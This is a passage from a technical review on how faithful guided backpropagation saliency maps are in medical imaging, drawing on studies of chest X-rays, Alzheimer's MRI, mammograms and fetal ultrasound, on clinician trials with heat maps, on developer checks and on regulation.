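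A natural benchmark would be the correlation between the guided maps of two properly trained networks, but the study does not report one because it had already dropped guided backpropagation. For the seven remaining methods, the median correlation between networks of the same type was mostly between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and Inception v3. It was higher for ResNet50 and Xception, with some values above 0.5. The correlation of 0.75 between the guided maps of a properly trained network and one trained on wrong diagnoses is high by this standard.

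### Training the same network again

A doctor would be uneasy if retraining a classifier changed which parts of the same scan it marked. Eitel and Ritter (2019) measured this in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, using 969 brain MRI scans from 193 people with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy people. They trained a three-dimensional network ten times with the same settings, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training images. The average of the accuracies for patients and healthy people ranged from 83% to 90% between runs.

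They used an atlas to divide the brain into named regions and scored each region in three ways: the sum of the map's absolute values, that sum divided by the region's size, and the ratio of the sum in patients to the sum in healthy people. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring regions two runs shared. The table gives the average overlap.

| Method | Sum | Sum divided by size | Patients relative to healthy people |
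|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Gradient × input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |

In Eitel and Ritter's comparison of four methods, guided backpropagation came second on every measure and almost tied with LRP on the first. When they compared the average maps voxel by voxel (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel), it was the second most consistent method for patients and the most consistent for healthy people. These are among the best quantitative results for guided backpropagation on medical images. Eitel and Ritter conclude that it and LRP produce the most coherent maps.

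The ten guided maps nevertheless looked clearly different from one another, even when averaged over all the correctly recognized patients. Only some marked the hippocampus, which is important for memory and shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Almost all marked the edges of the brain.

The first column of the table mainly reflects region size, which explains how such different maps can overlap by 96.6%. A large region has a large sum even if its average value is low, so the white matter and the cerebellum rank near the top in every run. A map with the same value everywhere would score 100%, since the ten largest regions would always rank highest. The second column corrects for region size, and the overlap for guided backpropagation is still about eight regions in ten.

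Guided backpropagation could produce some of that overlap by redrawing edges in the scans. The researchers had aligned every scan to the same template, so the outlines of the brain and its fluid-filled spaces lie in nearly the same places in each one. A method that traced these outlines would highlight the same regions in every run, whatever the network had learned. Repeating the comparison with untrained networks would show how much of the overlap comes from the scans alone.

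Arun and colleagues also tested repeatability, with an SSIM of 0.5 as the pass mark. Guided backpropagation maps from two separately trained Inception v3 networks passed for pneumonia but not for pneumothorax. When the second network was a DenseNet-121, they failed for both diseases. The randomization thresholds are a better baseline than 0.5, which is only the midpoint of the scale, because they measure how similar the maps of two different patients are. That value is about 0.30 for guided backpropagation on pneumonia, so an SSIM above 0.5 is a good result. XRAI had the best repeatability for pneumothorax, at 0.643, but its maps of different patients averaged 0.631.

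Sigut and colleagues object to Arun and colleagues' use of high repeatability as a sign of quality. An image can contain the same evidence in several places, and two equally accurate networks may learn to use different ones. Faithful maps of these two networks should differ.

The same objection applies to the Alzheimer's study. Eitel and Ritter suspect that the maps varied because each training run reached a different solution, yet they call methods that produce similar outcomes "highly preferable". If the networks did learn different solutions, a method that obscures the difference is worse. A developer could check this by covering the hippocampus in the scans and measuring whether the output changes more in networks whose maps mark it than in the others.

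### Outlines drawn by experts

To measure how well the maps agreed with experts, Arun and colleagues treated each map as a detector of diseased pixels. They gradually lowered a cut-off from the map's highest value and selected the pixels at or above it. At each step they calculated precision, the share of selected pixels inside the expert's outline, and recall, the share of the outlined area that the selected pixels cover. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect map. For a map of random numbers, it is about equal to the share of the image that the lesion covers.

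The low baseline was a single picture of where the disease usually occurs, made by averaging the outlines from all the other patients. The same picture was used for everyone, without the network or the patient's own X-ray. For pneumothorax it scored 0.142, and guided backpropagation's score was not significantly different. For pneumonia, where the outlines were boxes, it scored 0.465, higher than guided backpropagation. Only XRAI beat the baseline for both diseases. Networks trained specifically to locate the disease scored 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia, higher than any saliency method.

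The paper's supplement gives a second score, which differs between the two diseases. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the marked area has a higher value than a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.707 | 0.622 |
| Gradient map | 0.697 | 0.787 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 |
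| XRAI | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Average of the experts' marks | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.874 | 0.947 |

Guided backpropagation ranked second of eight methods for pneumothorax and seventh for pneumonia. A map that mainly highlights edges would produce this pattern, because a pneumothorax often appears as a thin, sharp line where the lung has pulled away from the chest wall, while pneumonia is usually a haze without a clear border. The type of annotation may also contribute, because a box around pneumonia includes healthy tissue and large even areas, which such a map leaves mostly blank. The study can't separate the two explanations, since all the pneumothorax cases had outlines and all the pneumonia cases had boxes.

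The team also scored maps from networks with random weights. For pneumothorax, the trained network's guided maps matched the outlines significantly better than the random network's. For pneumonia, there was no significant difference (p = 0.6), so the guided maps located the disease about as well without training as with it.

Guided backpropagation had passed the weight randomization test for pneumonia most clearly. Its maps changed when the weights did, but they came no closer to the affected area. A developer who ran only the SSIM test would have concluded that the map reflected what the network had learned about the disease.

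Expert outlines are also an imperfect standard for judging saliency maps. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, and a classifier can learn to recognize the tube. Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area. A faithful map of such a classifier would highlight the tube and score lower as a result.

### Alzheimer's patients and healthy people

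In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) compared heat maps with known anatomy, because no expert can outline Alzheimer's disease on a brain scan as a radiologist outlines a collapsed lung. They used the same collection of 969 scans and a network that classified 88% of the test images correctly. Their aim was to promote LRP, and they chose guided backpropagation as the comparison partly because Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, had found its heat maps more focused than those of the plain gradient.

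LRP and guided backpropagation both mostly marked regions that Alzheimer's disease is known to affect, including the hippocampus and the amygdala. LRP maps were much stronger for patients than for healthy people, while guided backpropagation maps were similar for both groups. In several regions, the guided backpropagation values were higher for healthy people.

Böhle and colleagues then checked whether map values in the hippocampus correlated with its volume in correctly recognized patients. One might expect a map that responds to the disease to mark a more shrunken hippocampus more strongly. For LRP, the correlation was −0.560, in the expected direction. For guided backpropagation, it was 0.096 (p = 0.77), which is compatible with no relationship.

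The comparison favours LRP because LRP divides the network's score for "Alzheimer's" among the voxels, so the values in the map add up to that score. If a patient has a score of 0.95 and a healthy person 0.1, the values in the patient's map add up to 9.5 times as much, regardless of where those values lie.

The strength of the guided map depends on how sure the network is. The output in this study is a probability p, and in a two-class network its derivative contains the factor p·(1 − p), which is 0.24 for p = 0.6 but only 0.0475 for p = 0.95. The map at p = 0.6 is therefore about five times as strong, even if the pattern is the same. This fits Böhle and colleagues' finding that guided values were highest for wrongly classified people, most of whom were healthy but classified as patients. They also took this as a sign that the network was unsure and its output easy to change.

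These scaling rules could also affect the result for the hippocampus. If a smaller hippocampus makes the network more confident, the whole LRP map becomes stronger and the whole guided backpropagation map becomes weaker. LRP could then show the expected correlation without marking the hippocampus more than any other region. A fairer test would use the hippocampus's share of each map's total.

LRP is also a questionable standard of comparison. The version that Böhle and colleagues preferred passes down only positive contributions, and Sixt and colleagues showed that the higher layers can then change little more than the overall scale of a map. The study therefore shows that the strength of a guided map is a poor measure of the evidence for Alzheimer's disease, but not that LRP locates this evidence better.

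The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps were more class-discriminative than guided backpropagation maps. However, the study it summarizes compared different people, and its LRP maps all explained the same class. The study didn't test whether the map of one scan changes when the user asks about the other class. Later summaries, including this review, leave out these limitations.

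### Doctors' ratings of the maps

Some of the most favourable evidence for guided backpropagation comes from eye specialists. Sigut and colleagues describe a study in which Singh and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network to recognize three retinal diseases and asked 14 clinicians to judge maps from 13 methods. The most suitable method depended on the medical problem. Arun and colleagues, who criticize guided backpropagation, acknowledge that the ophthalmologists and optometrists in that study rated it highly.

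This result deserves some weight because the raters knew what the diseases look like and could have rejected maps that marked irrelevant parts of the retina. However, their ratings measure how plausible the maps looked to them, so a highly rated map may still not be faithful to the model.

Two other retinal studies compared maps with clinicians' marks instead of asking for ratings. Van Craenendonck and colleagues tested ten methods on networks for diabetic retinopathy and found large differences between the heat maps and the experts' annotations. Ayhan and colleagues, who studied diabetic retinopathy and a form of macular degeneration, found that agreement depended significantly on both the network and the saliency method. This is a reason not to assume that a method's results on one network will hold for another. The account of these studies by Sigut and colleagues gives no separate figures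 for guided backpropagation, so the findings aren't evidence for or against it.

Evidence from brain tumour scans is mixed. The 2020 review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* describes a network that graded tumours on MRI scans. For correctly graded scans, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM were both most active in the tumour, but they also marked the nearby fluid-filled ventricles, which can show signs of malignancy. The guided backpropagation maps also contained some spurious patterns. The review links these patterns, and the attention to areas outside the tumour, to grading errors. If the link is real, the unusual maps were useful because they showed that the network relied on unreliable features.

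### Matching the marks without the diagnosis

A saliency method can match expert marks and still fail a randomization test, because matching the marks depends on where the map falls on the image, while the randomization test compares maps from trained and randomized networks. In the chest X-ray study, XRAI located the two diseases better than any other saliency method, but its maps stayed too similar after the network was fully randomized. XRAI starts by dividing the X-ray into small regions whose shapes come from the image. Even so, its maps located the diseases better with the trained network than with the randomized one, so training affected which regions it highlighted.

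The kind of lesion probably explains the results for guided backpropagation. The made-up scans with a sharp and a diffuse lesion showed that an edge-like filter can find a sharp-edged lesion without using the classifier. Randomizing the network's upper layers destroys its ability to diagnose but leaves the edges in the image, so the map still matches the lesion's outline.

One way to measure this effect is to score a filter that uses no classifier alongside the saliency maps. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) included such a control in a mammogram audit of Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion on three types of network. It did not test guided backpropagation, so only its design is relevant here.

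Jaheen tested whether saliency maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. For 1,345 mammograms with malignant lesions, Jaheen scored each map by the ratio of its average value per pixel inside the lesion to that in the rest of the breast. Each additional bit in the score means the ratio doubles, and a map with the same value everywhere scores 0. All three methods scored lower in dense breasts, by 0.86 bits for Grad-CAM, 0.62 for integrated gradients and 1.27 for occlusion.

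The control filter marks small spots that are brighter than their surroundings. It blurs the mammogram slightly (at 1 mm) and strongly (at 8 mm), subtracts the strongly blurred image from the slightly blurred one, and sets negative values to zero. A small bright spot remains after the subtraction because the strong blur fades it much more than the slight blur does. In the middle of a wide bright area, both blurs give nearly the same value, so the result is close to zero.

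The filter's maps were also worse in dense breasts, by 0.44 bits, or a lesion-to-background ratio about 26% lower. Part of the problem is therefore that lesions in dense tissue stand out less in the images themselves. All three saliency methods had a larger gap than the filter, but after Jaheen corrected for the number of comparisons, only the difference for occlusion remained significant. The audit doesn't give the filter's hit rate, so it can't show whether a spot filter finds cancers as well as a saliency map.

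Jaheen also tested Grad-CAM on every network, and integrated gradients on ResNet-50, after replacing all the weights with random ones. The gap between dense and other breasts disappeared, so it depended on something the networks had learned. With guided backpropagation, however, the gap might remain, because the method's map of a random network still reproduces the image and could retain differences between the mammograms themselves.

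The three methods that the audit did test scored 1.81 bits lower on calcifications, which are clusters of tiny bright specks, than on solid masses. Dense breasts contained more calcifications, which explained much of the gap in scores between dense and other breasts. The low score on calcifications may partly reflect the annotations, since each outline includes the ordinary tissue between the specks.

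## When such a map can serve as a clinical explanation

In the chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, guided backpropagation ranked second of eight methods at locating a pneumothorax, yet its maps changed little until the randomization test reached the network's lowest layer. A map can therefore highlight an area near the disease and still depend very little on the layers that produce the diagnosis. Whether it is clinically useful depends on what the viewer wants to know.

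### Four questions about one X-ray

Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" and the radiologist receives a guided backpropagation map with the label. The map shows roughly where the network's early layers respond to structure in the image, mostly lines and borders. The radiologist can already see these in the X-ray. The map may be more useful to a developer, because if a fine line is visible in the X-ray but missing from the map, the early layers may be filtering it out.

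A radiologist who asks where the pneumonia is wants to know about the patient, not the model. Any map can serve as a detector if it matches expert outlines often enough on new patients, even if nobody knows why it works. Guided maps did poorly at this in the X-ray study, where they located pneumonia less well than a single average picture of where other patients had it.

Most people would expect an explanation to show why the network chose "pneumonia" and not "heart failure". A guided backpropagation map can't show this, because the map for "heart failure" would probably look nearly the same.

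A tag highlighted in the map is worth covering to test whether the network uses it as a shortcut, but the network may still use a tag that the map leaves blank. Some shortcuts also have no specific location to highlight. A network that estimates the patient's age from bone density, or identifies the hospital from the film's contrast, uses information from the whole image.

### Finding shadows in ultrasound scans

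A guided map can do useful work when nobody treats it as an explanation. Meng, Baumgartner and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Shadow Detection in 2D Ultrasound Images*, used guided maps to find shadows in scans of unborn babies. Bone blocks the sound waves, so the area behind it appears dark, and software that measures the baby's head or abdomen can go wrong there. The researchers had thousands of scans labelled "shadow" or "shadow-free", but almost no outlines of the shadows themselves. They proceeded as follows:

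1. They trained a classifier to tell scans with shadows from scans without them.
2. They made a guided map of each new scan. It marked mainly the edges of the largest shadow and tended to miss the even area inside.
3. They painted over the pixels with the most extreme map values and gave the scan to a second network, which tried to produce a shadow-free version. They treated any difference between its output and the original scan as a sign of further shadow, and added these differences to the guided map.
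4. Separately, they scored each pixel by how close its brightness was to that of a typical shadow.
5. They multiplied this brightness score by a factor that shrinks with the distance d to the nearest marked area: confidence = brightness score × (1 − d/d_max), where d_max is the largest such distance in the scan.

For example, with a d_max of 50 pixels, a dark pixel with a brightness score of 0.8 gets a confidence of 0.72 if it lies 5 pixels from a marked edge, but only 0.16 if it lies 40 pixels away. The last step fills in the inside of the shadow and gives dark tissue elsewhere a lower confidence.

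The paper uses the Dice score to compare the results with hand-drawn outlines. The score is twice the overlap of two areas divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Map | 48 scans of other body parts | 643 brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method without a classifier | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Guided map alone | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Guided map plus the second network | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Final confidence map | 0.55 | 0.36 |

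The tendency to mark edges, which is a fault in an explanation, helps here because the later steps use the edges to locate the shadows. It doesn't matter whether the classifier relied on those edges, as long as the final map matches the outlines. The scores are somewhat inflated because Meng and colleagues chose the cut-offs for each map on the same scans they used for scoring. They also didn't try an ordinary edge filter in place of the guided map. Such a filter would have marked the baby's anatomy as well as the shadows, but without that test we don't know how much worse the result would have been.

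The group soon replaced this design. *Weakly Supervised Estimation of Shadow Confidence Maps in Fetal Ultrasound Imaging* (Meng, Sinclair and colleagues, 2018) describes the earlier steps as separate and linked by rules of thumb. The earlier design had used guided backpropagation to work without outlines. The new network learned from the whole-image labels and a smaller number of rough outlines, and it predicts the shadow map directly.

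### How a convincing map can mislead

A bad map used in a diagnosis may simply make the doctor more confident, whereas in the ultrasound method it produces a bad outline that a researcher can measure.

Suppose a classifier gives the right label for 90 of 100 patients. Its guided maps mostly follow the anatomy, so they look sensible for 95% of patients whether the label is right or wrong. On average, sensible maps then accompany 85.5 right labels and 9.5 wrong ones. A label with a sensible map is therefore right 90% of the time (85.5/95), the same as without the map, so seeing a sensible map doesn't help the doctor judge whether the label is right.

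Suppose a different method produces maps that look sensible for 95% of the right labels but only 30% of the wrong ones. A sensible map then raises the chance that the label is right to 85.5/88.5, or about 97%. A doctor who doesn't know how often maps look sensible for wrong labels may feel equally reassured by either method. With the guided map, the added confidence has no basis, and it may stop the doctor from taking a second look at a patient whose label is wrong.

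Doctors follow wrong advice even when no saliency map comes with it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so these figures don't predict what would happen in a real clinic. To protect against this kind of error, a map would have to look wrong when the model is wrong, and the doctor would have to notice and act on it.

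### What happened when clinicians saw heat maps

The best-known trial tested whether clinicians act on such a warning. Jabbour and colleagues published it in JAMA in 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarizes it. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI help, they were right about 73% of the time. Half saw only an AI model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, while the other half also saw a heat map on the chest X-ray. In its summary, the university doesn't name the method used to make the maps.

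With a reasonably accurate model, clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. Models deliberately trained to be biased, such as one that gave a high pneumonia rating to anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not help clinicians regain this lost accuracy, even though the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

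Signs of the model's bias were visible in these maps, but they still didn't help clinicians. The figures can't be applied to guided backpropagation, though there is little reason to expect guided maps to do better. They would probably mark ribs and the heart's border whether or not the model was biased, so clinicians would have fewer signs of bias to notice.

Two other studies found that heat maps added little to the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews both. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% to 88.5%, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In the other, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real shifts. The model was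 accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the effects of the heat map and the AI's prediction by showing the map first. They asked 94 radiographers and student radiographers to look for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. For examinations with an abnormality, average accuracy fell from 65.85% to 57.62% after participants saw the heat map, then rose to 72.35% after they saw the AI's prediction and its confidence.

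The fall is statistically significant, but the study doesn't show that heat maps in general are harmful. The team had picked an AI that performed poorly on these images, getting only 12 of the 21 examinations right, so even a faithful map could have pointed to the wrong place. No comparison group looked at the X-rays a second time without a map. The rise after the verdict is also hard to interpret, because participants judged single images before it and the whole examination after it. The method is slightly unclear too, since Rainey and colleagues call the maps Grad-CAM in one passage and attribute them to a different technique in another.

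Clinicians' opinions of explanations are much more favourable than the results of safety tests. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase. Only six of the 51 directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a wrong prediction. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In the two studies where explanations helped, researchers had designed them for this purpose, in one case by setting out contrasting arguments. More trust is good only if it is warranted, so the 24 favourable results don't show that patients would benefit.

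Grad-CAM appears in 20 of the 51 studies. Guided backpropagation appears in two, each time alongside several other methods. Neither of these two studies is among the six that directly tested safety, so there is hardly any direct evidence on how guided maps affect a doctor's decisions when the model is wrong.

### The case against explanations, and a reply

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had already argued in 2021 that doctors should not rely on such explanations for individual patients. Their article, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, describes a gap between what a heat map shows and what a viewer concludes from it. If a map highlights part of a lung, the model may have responded to the shadow of an infection, the shape of the heart's border, or a texture from the X-ray machine. The map doesn't show which, and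 a doctor will tend to assume the model used the feature a doctor would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend testing the model thoroughly on patients from inside and outside the hospital, and they warn against making explainability a condition for clinical use.

One reply is that testing measures how often a model is right, while a doctor has to decide whether it is right about one patient. An explanation could in principle help with that decision. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) consider explainability a necessary complement to clinical testing and value it for detecting bias and spurious correlations. They accept that explanations can mislead, but expect this to be rare.

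Little evidence supports that expectation, because only six of the 51 clinician studies directly tested for the danger, and two of them found harm. The reply is more convincing for developers than for doctors at the bedside. A developer can follow up a suspicious map with experiments, and Ghassemi and her co-authors also think explanations can help find faults in a model. Their objection applies more strongly to guided backpropagation than to heat maps in general. With Grad-CAM, the viewer has to guess which feature in the highlighted area mattered, but with a guided map, the viewer can't even assume that the area mattered more for this diagnosis than for another.

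### Checks to run before anyone sees the map

A developer can test how much these problems affect a particular model's maps. The first four checks below compare maps, and running them once per model version on a sample of patients is enough. The fifth can run for every patient.

1. Explain another class. Make a second map of the same scan for the most likely alternative diagnosis.
2. Randomize the final layers. Replace the weights of the output layer and the last block of convolutional layers, and make the map again.
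3. Compare with an edge filter. Apply a filter that has no access to the network.
4. Compare with another patient's map. This gives the similarity that two maps have merely because both scans show a chest.
5. Cover the marked region. Measure how the scores change, and do the same for regions of equal size elsewhere. Use at least two kinds of fill, because the choice of fill can change the result.

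The fourth check gives the others a baseline. For example, a correlation of 0.6 between maps for two diagnoses is low if maps of different patients have a correlation of 0.8.

A small project can do such testing. Hassan, Hathah and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques*, trained a tumour classifier on 253 MRI images. To check its maps, they randomized weights, altered the images, tested whether the integrated gradients values add up as they should, and compared the maps with occlusion results. They ran these checks on 3,000 images from a separate collection. They don't list a comparison between the two classes, which would matter most for guided backpropagation.

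### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier gives a chest X-ray the logits 3.0 for pneumonia, 1.0 for heart failure and −0.5 for neither, which makes the probability of pneumonia about 86%. The guided backpropagation map is brightest on a shadow in the lower right lung and also marks the ribs and the heart's border. The classifier's developer compares maps by the rank correlation of their absolute values.

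| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Map for "heart failure" | Correlation 0.96 |
| Final layers randomized | Correlation 0.93 |
| Edge filter | Correlation 0.71 |
| Maps of different patients, average of 50 pairs | Correlation 0.58 |
| Shadow covered | Lead falls from 2.0 to 1.7 |
| Ten other regions covered, one at a time | Lead falls by 0.2 on average, by 0.5 at most |

The map for "heart failure" is far more similar to the original map than another patient's map is. The map therefore depends much more on whose chest it shows than on which diagnosis it is supposed to explain, so the developer can't present it as a reason for choosing pneumonia. The result for the final layers supports the same conclusion. If these two correlations had been close to 0.58, the developer could have said that the map responds to the class and to the upper layers, but not yet that it marks the right pixels.

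The correlation with the edge filter means little on its own, since a network may have good reason to use edges. Together with the first two results, it suggests that the map shows the image's edges instead of a reason for the prediction. If the maps of different patients had a correlation of 0.95, a clinician would also learn little about an individual patient from the map.

Covering the shadow lowers the lead by 0.3, which is well within the range for regions the map didn't emphasize. The shadow may be pneumonia, but the test gives no evidence that the network relied on it. The developer then covers a metal marker in the corner of the film, which the map shows only faintly, and the lead falls to 0.2, so most of the preference for pneumonia came from the marker rather than the lung. A radiologist who had seen only the guided map would have found a bright shadow in a plausible place and probably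 accepted the label.

Suppose instead that covering the shadow had lowered the lead to 0.4 with both kinds of fill. The developer could then tell the radiologist that without this area the network would have scored pneumonia only slightly above heart failure. But the evidence for that statement would be the covering test. The guided map would only have suggested which area to cover, and the radiologist could have pointed to the same shadow without a map.

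Based on the results in the table, an accurate caption would be "structures that the network's early layers respond to". Even a correct caption may not prevent misreading. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants saw saliency maps and separate scores for the relevance of facial regions. They rated the two similarly and used their names interchangeably. If users overlook this kind of difference, they will probably also overlook the difference between "responds to" and "decided because of". In that case, it is safer not to show the doctor the map.

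### What the alternatives do better

Other methods avoid some of these faults, but each has its own.

| Method | Advantage over a guided map | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | True derivative of the score, which changes with the class and the upper layers | Noisy, and valid only for tiny changes to the pixels |
| Grad-CAM | Changes with the class, and lets negative evidence cancel positive evidence | Coarse, so it can't separate two findings in the same area |
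| Integrated gradients | Values add up to a known change in the score | Depends on the reference image |
| Occlusion | Measures the network's response to a real change in the image | Depends on patch and fill, and can miss duplicated evidence |

The advantage of integrated gradients comes from comparing the image x with a reference image x′, which is often black. If f is the score, the value for pixel i is

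(x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x,

and the values of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness. The values of a guided map have no such total, as the three-pixel network showed.

Completeness doesn't guarantee a useful map. A hypothetical pneumothorax classifier might compute its score from a single pixel x as f = 10 − 2x. Healthy lung has a pixel value of 4 and scores 2, while trapped air is black, with a pixel value of 0, and scores 10. With a black reference, the trapped-air pixel x and the reference x′ are both 0, so the pixel gets an attribution of 0, even though its darkness is the only reason for the high score. With healthy lung as the reference, its attribution is (0 − 4) × (−2) = 8, the difference between the two scores. A developer who uses integrated gradients on X-rays therefore has to choose a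 reference that makes clinical sense, and should state it.

Occlusion comes closest to what the radiologist wants to know, because it measures how the network's output changes when part of the image is covered. It fails if the same evidence appears twice. Suppose the score is the brightness of the brighter of two spots, and both have brightness 5. Covering either spot leaves the score at 5, so occlusion marks neither, although covering both would remove all the evidence. Covering pairs of regions would reveal this, but with 50 regions there are 1,225 pairs to test instead of 50 single regions.

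To answer "why pneumonia and not heart failure?", a developer can apply occlusion or the gradient to the difference between the two logits, as was done with the lead in the invented case. This avoids marking evidence that supports both diagnoses equally.

Showing several maps side by side has limited value because the maps can conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A doctor who sees conflicting maps may prefer the one that looks most plausible. It is better for the developer to choose a method for a stated question, check it on the actual network, and show one map or none.

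### What the rules require

Neither EU nor US rules require a manufacturer to supply a saliency map. The EU's AI Act is technology-neutral, according to Barbosa and colleagues. It requires high-risk systems to come with enough information for the organizations that use them to interpret the output, understand its limits and oversee the system effectively, but it doesn't prescribe heat maps or any other explanation method. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system should also be able to keep in mind automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

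According to the University of Michigan, US Food and Drug Administration guidance calls for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heat map to an X-ray classifier would not exempt it from device regulation.

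Guided maps that look the same for every diagnosis don't help a hospital interpret a model's output, even if the manufacturer presents them for that purpose. The hospital would learn more from a table of the model's error rates for different groups of patients and a list of the shortcuts the developer has tested for.
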